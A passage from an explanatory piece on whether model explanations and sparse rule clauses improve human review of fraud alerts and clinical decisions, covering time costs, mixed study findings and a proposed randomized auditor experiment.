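Even a short delay per alert can noticeably reduce how many alerts an analyst reviews. If an analyst needs 60 seconds for an alert and reading an explanation adds ten, the analyst can review 411 alerts in eight hours instead of 480. To stop as much fraud as before, the analyst would have to catch about 17% more fraud per alert (480/411 ≈ 1.17).

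A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that explanations have no effect, because a small experiment can miss a small improvement. The two studies disagree even though they used the same kind of task and similar explanations, so it's risky to apply either result to an audit team with different data and a different kind of model. Taking ten seconds to read a reason also slows down an auditor who spends weeks on one pharmacy far less than someone who clears hundreds of alerts a day.

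### How far the results apply to rules

A post-hoc explanation can fail to improve a decision because it misdescribes the model, or because the person ignores it, misreads it or finds it persuasive when the prediction is wrong. A sparse rule that itself makes the prediction removes only the first problem. The price experiments suggest that the others can remain. The formula described the model exactly, but people corrected the model's worst mistake less often when they could see the formula.

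Rules have advantages that these experiments didn't test. An analyst can read "three rejected cards in five minutes" faster than a bar chart of 20 features, so a clause might avoid much of the delay. Unlike a highlighted patch on an X-ray, a clause also states a definite condition that the analyst can check in the records. But it leaves out everything else about the case, and a reader who finds it convincing may not look further.

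None of these experiments gave doctors or auditors a sparse learned rule for decisions about real patients or real claims. Students and online workers read the rule sets and rule lists, and the professionals saw other kinds of explanation. The closest to a clinical test is the 2025 Texas study of 2HELPS2B, a seizure score that adds up points rather than a rule. Specialists reported the score together with a recommended monitoring time, so the study can't show whether knowing the reasons behind the score mattered.

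A direct test would be fairly simple with a rule set, because the program can make a prediction with or without showing the clause. Researchers could randomly assign auditors to see only the flag or the flag with its clause, and include some flags they know are wrong. They could then count how many frauds each group finds per hour and how many honest pharmacies it investigates. A third group with only the claims data would show whether the rule helps.
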